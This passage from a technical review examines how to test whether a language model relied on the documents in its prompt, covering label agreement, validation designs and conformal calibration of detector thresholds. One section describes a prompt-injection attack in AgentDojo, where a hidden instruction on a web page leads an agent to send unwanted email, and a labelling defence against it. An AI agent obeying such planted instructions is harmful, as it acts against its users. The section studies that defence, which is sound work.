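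Keeping the original answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the document either. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, models in one earlier study followed a fluently written false passage 96% of the time, whereas crudely swapping one name for another can make the text implausible. A model that answers "Elena Moretti" may have read the altered newsletter and rejected it, perhaps because another paragraph still mentioned "Mayor Moretti".

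### Labels from readers

An outsider who can't query the closed model again can still have people or language models compare the answer with the documents and label whether it used them. Most of the evidence for Sightline depends on labels of this kind. Xu and colleagues used three language models from different companies, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. Each model read the complete prompt, the input in question and the output, and judged by fixed rules whether the output reflected the input. The models then saw each other's labels and reasons for up to three rounds, and the final label was the one at least two of them supported. The procedure follows *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), which is also the source of their notion of reach.

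Before this discussion, the labellers' agreement was 0.76 on *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is how often two labellers agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the observed proportions. With about 13% of inputs unused, $P_e$ is $0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$, so a kappa of 0.76 means two labellers agreed about 95% of the time. Two of the researchers also labelled 200 inputs independently, and the kappa for all five labellers was 0.74.

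That is good agreement, but the 5% disagreement matters because unused inputs are rare. A given pair of labellers disagreed on about two inputs for every five unused inputs in the data. If many of those disagreements are about whether an input was used, the reference is less reliable for the class that is hardest for a detector.

High agreement doesn't make these labels evidence of internal use, since none of the labellers could see what the model had done. *From Storage to Access* (2026) uses this kind of label to infer where statements came from. GPT-4o judged whether each statement a model had added could be derived from the retrieved information, and the paper attributed those that couldn't to the model's parameters. That inference is fairly reasonable, since a statement that doesn't follow from the documents must have come from somewhere else, though the model may have made it up. But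 a statement that does follow from the documents didn't necessarily come from them, because the model may also have stored it.

### Why hallucination labels don't measure use

The labels in RAGTruth and HalluRAG, which Furumai and colleagues used for CORTEX, have the same limitation because they record support. It is tempting to reuse them by counting supported answers as "used" and unsupported ones as "unused". An example with 1,000 invented answers shows what would happen:

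| | The model used the documents | The model did not use them |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer | 500 | 300 |
| Unsupported answer | 80 | 120 |

The 300 are answers like the pharmacist's, where the model recalled something that the documents also contain. In the other 80, the model misread a table or got a sum wrong. A detector that matched the hallucination labels perfectly would be wrong about whether the model used the documents in 380 cases out of 1,000. Nobody has filled in this table for RAGTruth's answers, so the true number of errors could be much smaller or larger. More annotators wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show whether the model used the documents.

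### Open models treated as closed

With an open model, a researcher can build a stronger reference and then hide the internals from the detector. The researcher can score the original answer under any altered prompt, which measures counterfactual dependence without sampling. Copying internal states from one run to another, as van Dort and Heuss did for citations, comes closest to observing internal use. Training a fact into the weights, as Trinh and colleagues did, lets the researcher control what the model has stored.

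Xu and colleagues ran the best test so far of surrogates on open models, and they used none of this. Their reference was the labels for reach, which required no access to the models.

Even a strong reference on open models would not settle whether it applies to a much larger closed model. Brink and colleagues found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could recall roughly half of the Wikipedia names in their sample. The larger model will have stored more, so the document will less often be its only source for a fact.

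Before the extra training, Trinh and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gain from the documents disappeared when they removed the passage that a method ranked highest. Across the four methods, Qwen3-8B lost between 19 and 44% of the gain, and Qwen3-32B lost between 5 and 25%. The larger model was apparently better at answering from the other passages or from what it had stored. This compares only two models from one family, but it suggests that error rates measured on small open models may be lower than those for the largest closed ones.

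### A validation design for one closed model

An outsider who can send prompts to the closed model doesn't have to rely on open models alone. Brink and colleagues made sure that only one source was available for each answer, and their way of testing what a model has stored needs only its text output. The same idea works on a closed model:

1. Collect about 1,000 questions with short answers, such as a name or a number, from documents on different subjects. Take one question from each document, because errors on the same document tend to occur together. Include about 100 invented facts.
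2. Ask the closed model each question without documents, in three different wordings and ten times per wording. Count a fact as *unknown* if the right answer never appears and as *known* if it appears at least 27 times out of 30. Discard the rest.
3. Keep 300 known and 300 unknown facts, and ask the closed model about them again with five documents in the prompt, as in the table below. Tell it to give only the name or number.
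4. Write down the label for every case, the reasons for excluding any answers, and the detector's cut-off.
5. Only then run the surrogate.

The second step uses repeated attempts to catch facts that the model recalls only occasionally. If the model gives the right name in one answer out of ten, three attempts would miss it 73% of the time and thirty would miss it 4% of the time.

| Fact | Documents given to the closed model | Documents given to the surrogate | Label |
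|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | One contains the fact, four are irrelevant | The same | The closed model used the document with the fact |
| Unknown | Two contain the fact, three are irrelevant | The same | The closed model used at least one of the two |
| Known | Five irrelevant documents | The same | No document supplied the fact |
| Known | Five irrelevant documents | One of the five replaced by a document containing the fact | The closed model did not use the added document |
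| Known | One contains the fact, four are irrelevant | The same | Internal use uncertain; measure dependence by asking again |

The labels for unknown facts apply only when the closed model answers correctly. If the supplied documents contain two copies of a fact, an outsider can't tell which one the model used, so a detector should count as right if it flags either. If the detector detects the use of invented facts much more often than real ones, some of the "unknown" facts were probably in the training data, or the invented ones are unrealistically easy to detect.

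The fourth row matters most for internal use. The added document contains the answer, but the closed model never received it and so can't have used it. This row also removes a shortcut in Brink and colleagues' training data, where the passage contained the name only if the model had read it there. If the closed model gives the same answer in the fourth and fifth rows, the surrogate receives identical text in both and must produce the same verdict. A detector that labels the fifth row "used" will then make a false attribution in the fourth, which shows the error floor in practice.

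The fourth row tests only the stronger claim that the closed model used the document internally. A verdict about reach wouldn't be wrong in this row, because the text does look as if the document reached the answer. The row's error rate also doesn't predict the error rate in normal use, where the surrogate receives the documents that the closed model had.

If a row contains 300 cases and the detector makes no errors on them, its error rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. If it is wrong on 10% of them, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. The rows shouldn't be combined into one accuracy figure, because the outsider chose how many cases to put in each.

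For the fifth row, 100 of the known facts are probably enough. The outsider asks about each fact 20 times with the relevant document, 20 times with an irrelevant one, and 20 times with no documents, which makes 6,000 queries. Twenty answers give only a rough estimate for a single fact, but averaging over 100 facts keeps the random error in each comparison to at most about 3 points. The results show how often the closed model's answers depend on documents that repeat what it has already stored, and whether the detector's scores rise with that dependence.

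Labelling the answers before seeing the detector's output matters most for borderline cases. If the closed model replies "Moretti, I believe, although the documents don't mention her", someone who has already seen the detector's output may count or exclude the answer to fit it. The outsider should also send all the queries within a few days and record the model's version, since a later update can let the model answer from memory a question it previously couldn't.

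## Measuring and bounding the error rates

A single accuracy figure weights misses and false attributions equally, even though the harm they do can differ. Suppose a pharmacist learns that page 12 of a safety report contains an error and wants to find the past answers that relied on it. A miss leaves a wrong answer uncorrected, while a false attribution only means rechecking a sound one. The two errors can also hurt different people. If a company pays publishers whenever an answer relies on their articles, a publisher loses money when the detector misses a use of its article, and the company loses money when it pays for an article the answer didn't rely on.

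### What a verdict is worth

Even separate error rates don't show how far to trust a verdict, because that also depends on how many documents went unused. With Qwen3-8B reading its own answers, Xu and colleagues set Sightline's threshold so that it missed about 1% of the used inputs. It then recognised 65.6% of the unused ones. (They measured the miss rate per call to the model, and the arithmetic below treats it as a rate per document.)

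Take 1,000 documents, of which 130 went unused. Sightline wrongly judges 1% of the 870 used documents "unused", which is about 9, and correctly recognises about 85 of the 130. So about 9 of its 94 "unused" verdicts are wrong. If only 20 documents went unused, it makes about 10 wrong "unused" verdicts and 13 right ones, so about 10 of 23 are wrong, although the detector is the same. In general, if $u$ is the share of unused documents, $m$ the miss rate and $r$ the share of unused documents that the detector recognises, the share of "unused" verdicts that are wrong is

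$$\frac{m(1-u)}{m(1-u) + r u}.$$

| Unused documents in 1,000 | "Unused" verdicts | Wrong | "Used" verdicts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 | 10 (43%) | 977 | 7 (0.7%) |
| 130 | 94 | 9 (9%) | 906 | 45 (5%) |
| 900 | 591 | 1 (0.2%) | 409 | 310 (76%) |

The last row is roughly the case where a search component returns ten passages and the model needs only one. At the same error rates, three quarters of the "used" verdicts would be wrong.

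The relative harm of the two errors can change the conclusion again. Suppose a false attribution does one unit of harm and a miss does ten. With 130 unused documents, Sightline's 9 misses and 45 false attributions do about 132 units of harm, whereas assuming that the model used every document does 130, so the detector would not help at this threshold. With 900 unused documents, it would reduce the harm from 900 units to 320.

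The F1 score also depends on how common each class is. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, 93% of the answers to scientific questions were hallucinated but only 2.5% of the answers to commonsense questions. Thresholds fitted where hallucinations were common gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar material but 0.06 on the commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would have given about 0.05.

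### How conformal calibration limits misses

Xu and colleagues chose the 1% in advance. *Conformal calibration* sets a detector's threshold so that, under one condition, its miss rate stays below a chosen limit $\alpha$ on average. It works with any score but requires examples of documents that the model is known to have used.

The main complication is that errors come in clusters. If a program sends the model the same template a hundred times, a detector that misses one document in it will probably miss most of the others. A hundred such examples contain little more information than one, so the method counts groups instead of documents:

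1. Sort the labelled cases into groups, so that cases which a detector might miss together share a group. Xu and colleagues used repository families.
2. From each of the $n$ groups that contain a used document, draw one used document at random.
3. Compute the readout's score for each drawn document, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
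5. Take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, and judge a new document "unused" only if its score is below it.

For example, with nine groups and $\alpha = 20\%$, $k = \lfloor 0.2 \times 10 \rfloor = 2$. If the lowest three scores are −1.2, 0.4 and 1.1, the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.4. A new document with a score of −0.5 then counts as unused, and one with a score of 0.7 counts as used.

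Suppose that the closed model did use the new document, and that its group could be swapped with any of the other nine without changing the probabilities, a condition called *exchangeability*. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the two lowest places, which has probability 2/10. With $n$ groups the probability is at most $k/(n+1)$, which is never more than $\alpha$.

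The same reasoning explains why a limit of 1% requires at least 99 groups. With 98 groups, $0.01 \times 99 = 0.99$ rounds down to zero, so there is no threshold and the detector has to judge every document "used". A used document would score lower than all 98 others with probability 1/99, slightly more than 1%, so even a score that low isn't unusual enough. A limit of 5% requires 19 groups, and 10% requires nine.

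In *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) proposed drawing one case per group for data such as several measurements for each patient. The method discards most of the labelled cases, so another random draw can give quite a different threshold, as Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) point out in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*. Dunn and colleagues recommend repeating the draw when a guarantee is required.

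### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee is an average over groups, not the probability that a particular verdict is right. The base-rate table shows how much the two can differ. When 20 of 1,000 documents are unused, Sightline can mislabel only 1% of the used documents as unused and still be wrong in 43% of its "unused" verdicts.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets that an outsider might have collected, and the actual set may be unlucky. With 150 groups and a limit of 1%, $k$ is 1 and the threshold is the lowest of the 150 scores. The true miss rate is above 1% if none of those scores comes from the lowest-scoring 1% of used documents, which has a probability of $0.99^{150}$, or about 22%. With 230 groups, $k$ is 2 and the probability of exceeding the limit is about 33%, but using the lowest score as the threshold instead of the second-lowest would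 reduce it to just below 10%. Xu and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold of this kind, which keeps the risk of exceeding the limit to at most 10%. Sightline then recognised 33.7 to 58.0% of unused inputs, depending on the model, instead of 43.9 to 65.6%.

A detector with a low average error rate can still do badly on some kinds of case. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues set each method's threshold to miss 5% of used inputs overall. Among the most confident fifth of outputs, Sightline missed 10.1%, leave-one-out removal 18.5% and the Fisher signal 27.4%. They fixed this by calibrating each fifth separately. With the miss rate limited to 1%, Sightline missed between 0.73% and 0.94% of used inputs in every fifth and still recognised 42.5% to 61.0% of unused inputs.

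Languages can differ in the same way. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) uses conformal calibration to produce sets of possible labels that should include the right one 90% of the time. A threshold calibrated on all 51 languages together fell short of that in 16 of them, and reached only 84% in Khmer. Using a separate threshold for each language raised coverage to at least 91% on average in every language. But each subgroup then needs its own labelled data, so an outsider who wants a 1% limit in both English and Khmer needs at least 99 groups in each.

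### How many unused documents Sightline recognises

A limit on misses is easy to meet, since a detector that judges every document "used" never misses one. A detector with random scores can also meet a 1% limit, but it would recognise only about 1% of unused documents. Xu and colleagues therefore calibrated every method the same way at $\alpha = 1\%$ and compared how many unused inputs each one recognised. They calibrated on about 1,000 repository families and tested on the rest, using 1,000 random splits. In a second test, they calibrated on 152 to 155 families from their older collection instead. The ranges cover the four open models, each reading its own outputs.

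| Method | Unused inputs recognised, same collection (%) | Unused inputs recognised, calibrated on another collection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 43.9–65.6 | 43.8–60.1 |
| Best competing method for each model | 22.4–37.7 | 28.6–38.4 |
| Replacing the text | 15.0–22.2 | 0.3–15.7 |
| Leave-one-out removal | 13.2–18.9 | 0.3–16.8 |
| Fisher signal, summed over 32 tokens | 0.6–12.1 | 3.1–22.1 |

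Replacing the text came closest to Sightline on Macro-F1 for the three ordinary transformers, but here it recognises only about a third as many unused inputs as Sightline does, because the two tests depend on different parts of the score distribution. With a 1% limit, the threshold must be below the scores of all but the lowest-scoring 1% of used documents. If a method scores more than 1% of used documents near zero, perhaps because the prompt repeats their content, its threshold must also be near zero, and it can recognise only the unused documents that score even lower. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens as the number of groups grows.

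Sightline missed about 1% of used inputs in both tests, and several competing methods missed more. With only 152 to 155 families, $k$ is 1, so exchangeable families would have given a miss rate of about 0.65%. The small excess suggests that the two collections aren't quite exchangeable.

The results don't depend on trivial inputs such as constants in the program's code, which helps if you are interested in documents. Sightline recognised 48.2 to 68.9% of the unused inputs whose values a language model had filled in, but only 34.9 to 59.3% of the unused constants. It still found all 476 planted values at the 1% threshold.

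### A test on an agent under attack

Xu and colleagues then tried the calibrated detector on a practical task. An *agent* is a language model that can call tools, for example to read a web page or send an email. A hidden instruction on the page may make it send an email the user didn't want. One defence attaches a label such as "untrusted" to every input and copies it to each tool call that might depend on that input. The cautious version copies all the labels to every call, so many harmless calls are needlessly labelled "untrusted" and a strict policy blocks them.

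They replayed tool calls that a Qwen3-8B agent had made under attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, and tested the methods on 120 turns from 106 episodes. They treated each episode as a group and set $\alpha$ to 5%. A limit of 1% would presumably have been impossible with so few episodes, some of which were set aside for testing. Sightline removed 50.0% of the needless labels and missed 3.9% of the used inputs, averaged over episodes. AttnTrace removed 38.3% of the needless labels, though its difference from Sightline could be due to chance, and the other six methods removed at most 15.7%.

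The remaining labels were enough to block all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. As with the planted values, zero failures don't imply a zero failure rate, and the true rate could be as high as 8.4% at 95% confidence. The material was also harder than ordinary programs. Sightline's AUROC for telling used from unused inputs was 84.7, compared with 93.4 to 96.8 before. Still, this test is better evidence of usefulness than another accuracy score, because it measures how both errors affect the program. The agent was an open model reading its own calls, so the test doesn't show how well a surrogate would do.

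### Moving the threshold to a closed model

The easiest way to set a threshold for a closed model is to calibrate it on the surrogate's own answers, for which labels are available. But the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and here a different model wrote them. If used documents score slightly lower with the closed model's answers, perhaps because that model rewords them more, the miss rate rises above the limit.

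A hypothetical example shows how a small shift in scores can change the error rates. Suppose the scores of used and unused documents follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold gives Sightline's rates of 1% misses and 65.6% recognised. Suppose also that all scores are half a standard deviation lower on the closed model's answers.

| 870 used and 130 unused documents | Surrogate's own answers | Closed model's answers |
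|---|---|---|
| Misses | 9 (1.0%) | 29 (3.4%) |
| False attributions | 45 (34%) | 24 (18%) |
| Macro-F1 (out of 100) | 86.6 | 88.4 |

The miss rate more than triples, but Macro-F1 rises because false attributions fall by enough to offset the extra misses. A similar Macro-F1 on another model's answers is therefore no evidence that the miss rate is still 1%.

Xu and colleagues report only macro-F1 for surrogate reading, using the threshold that maximises it rather than the calibrated one. Furumai and colleagues report only AUROC and average precision for CORTEX, neither of which gives an error rate at a fixed threshold. The same is true of *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), in which readouts trained on one model also detected hallucinations in other models' answers. The readouts' AUROC on those answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC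 on the model's own answers.

Tan and colleagues' detector missed 5 of the 83 hallucinated answers from GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model, for an error rate of 6%. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere between 2% and 14%. They hadn't calibrated the detector's threshold to keep the rate below a set limit, and the rate measures missed hallucinations, not errors in detecting whether an answer relied on supplied documents.

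*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) comes closest to a calibrated test. Sinha calibrated several hallucination detectors to catch 95% of hallucinated answers, using about 600 such answers in the larger datasets. On RAGTruth, which includes answers from closed models, a detector based on text similarity caught 94.5% of hallucinated answers but also flagged 88% of the sound ones. On a set of correct answers paired with ones ChatGPT had made up, it flagged every correct answer.

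One detector tested on the ChatGPT data compared attention to the document with attention to the answer. ChatGPT's attention is hidden, so the attention values must have come from another model. This detector caught 98.6% of the hallucinated answers but also flagged all of the correct ones. GPT-4o mini, asked to judge the answers directly, caught 67% of the hallucinated answers and flagged 7% of the correct ones.

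Sinha's results show that a detector can be calibrated successfully on closed models' answers and still be useless. They don't show what happens when a threshold set on one model's answers is applied to another's, because he calibrated and tested on the same datasets. So no one seems to have measured the miss rate of a surrogate that is calibrated on its own answers and then applied to a closed model's. Xu and colleagues could calculate the equivalent rate for their twelve pairs of open models from their existing scores.

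Even those twelve figures wouldn't give a guarantee for a new closed model. If the answers may come from a model outside the calibration data, each model counts as one group. With four models, the lowest possible limit is 20%, since $\lfloor 0.2 \times 5 \rfloor = 1$, and a 1% limit would require at least 99 models. The new model would also have to be exchangeable with the calibration models, and the largest commercial models are hardly exchangeable with four small open ones. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the case where a few observations from the new group are already available, which may be more practical.

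Calibrating on the closed model's own answers is better. The 300 unknown facts in the validation design, each from a different document, can serve as the groups. If the closed model answers all 300 questions correctly, $k$ is 3 for a limit of 1%. The guarantee then covers short answers containing facts that the closed model hadn't learned, but not the pharmacist's question, because the model had probably already learned the interaction. The calibration cases for reach can resemble the real ones much more closely, since readers can label any answer.

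### When the model or the questions change

Even a carefully calibrated threshold can stop working if the provider updates the closed model without notice or users start asking different kinds of questions. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines which guarantees remain valid when the deployed configuration differs from the one used for calibration.

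On the related task of comparing pairs of answers, *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates a language model to keep the error rate among the decisions it makes at or below 10%. The error rate reached up to 20% when the calibration questions were easier than the test questions. When the calibration questions were harder, the error rate was only 3.5 to 6.7%, but the model withheld decisions that it could have made within the limit.

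*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that, for two of the models it tested, a threshold calibrated on one multiple-choice test rejected every answer on another. Recalibrating on 25 new examples wasn't enough to limit the error rate to 10% at 95% confidence, because even 25 examples without an error only put the rate below 11.3%.

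An outsider can check for updates to the closed model by regularly sending it 100 prompts with newly planted values and counting how many the detector misses. Four or more misses occur less than 2% of the time if the true miss rate is still 1%, but 74% of the time if it has risen to 5%. Four misses is therefore a sensible threshold for an alarm, though three or fewer don't prove that nothing has changed. The outsider can also compare the surrogate's scores on ordinary answers from week to week, which requires no labels and may reveal a change in style.

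Neither check would reveal that a retrained model had learned the warfarin report and now gives the same warning from memory. The outsider can detect this only by asking the question again without the report.

After a model update, the detector needs new calibration scores. Combining them with the old ones would mix two models, and the guarantee would not hold for either. The new calibration can start with a limit of 5%, which requires 19 groups, and move to 1% once there are 99. The detector shouldn't give any "unused" verdicts until it has the first 19 groups.

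### When to give no verdict

Conformal calibration can limit false attributions as well. The outsider draws one *unused* document from each group and sets a second, higher threshold that few of these documents' scores exceed. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) similarly limits false alarms by calibrating on prompts that don't lead to hallucinations. The detector labels a document "unused" if its score is below the lower threshold and "used" if it is above the higher one, and abstains on scores in between.

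With the bell curves from the earlier example and a 1% limit on both errors, the detector would abstain on about a third of all documents. Of 1,000 documents with 130 unused, it would judge about 572 "used", and one or two of those verdicts would be wrong. Of the 94 "unused" verdicts, 9 would still be wrong, because the lower threshold is unchanged. Making the "unused" verdicts more reliable requires a stricter limit on misses, but a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 groups, and the detector would recognise fewer unused documents.

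Abstaining can leave most questions open. One judge in *SCOPE*, calibrated to a 10% error limit on a benchmark, decided only 24.8% of that benchmark's comparisons. An outsider should therefore report how often the detector abstains, since it can otherwise look accurate by answering only the easy cases.

The outsider should abstain, whatever the score, if the replay is incomplete, for example because it lacks a hidden system prompt. The same applies if the answer is unlike the calibration cases, such as a two-page summary when calibration used one-word answers. The outsider should also withhold any verdict on internal use if the closed model gives the same answer without the document.

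### What to report with a verdict

The reader of a "used" or "unused" verdict needs to know whether it concerns reach, counterfactual dependence or internal use, and which models wrote and read the answer. The two error rates should appear separately, with their margins of error, the date of the calibration and the source of its labels. The reader also needs an estimate of how many documents go unused, because the error rates alone don't show how often a verdict is wrong. Furumai and colleagues say that a detector shouldn't be the only safeguard for critical decisions, and that a person may still need to check the result in high-stakes fields.

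For the pharmacist, such a report might read as follows (the figures are invented):

> The commercial model used the warning on page 12 in its answer, according to our test. We ran an open model, Qwen3-8B, on the full prompt and the answer. In the first week of October, we set its threshold for a "used" verdict on 300 answers from the same commercial model, each about a different document, so that it would miss at most 1% of used documents on average. In a separate test, it wrongly judged 100 of 300 unused documents "used" (33%, with an interval of 28 to 39%). About one document in eight goes unused in this application, so roughly 5% of "used" verdicts are wrong. We did not test whether the commercial model would have given the same warning without the report.

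The last sentence matters most if the manufacturer revises its advice. To find out whether correcting page 12 would change the answer, the pharmacist still has to put the corrected report into the prompt and ask again.
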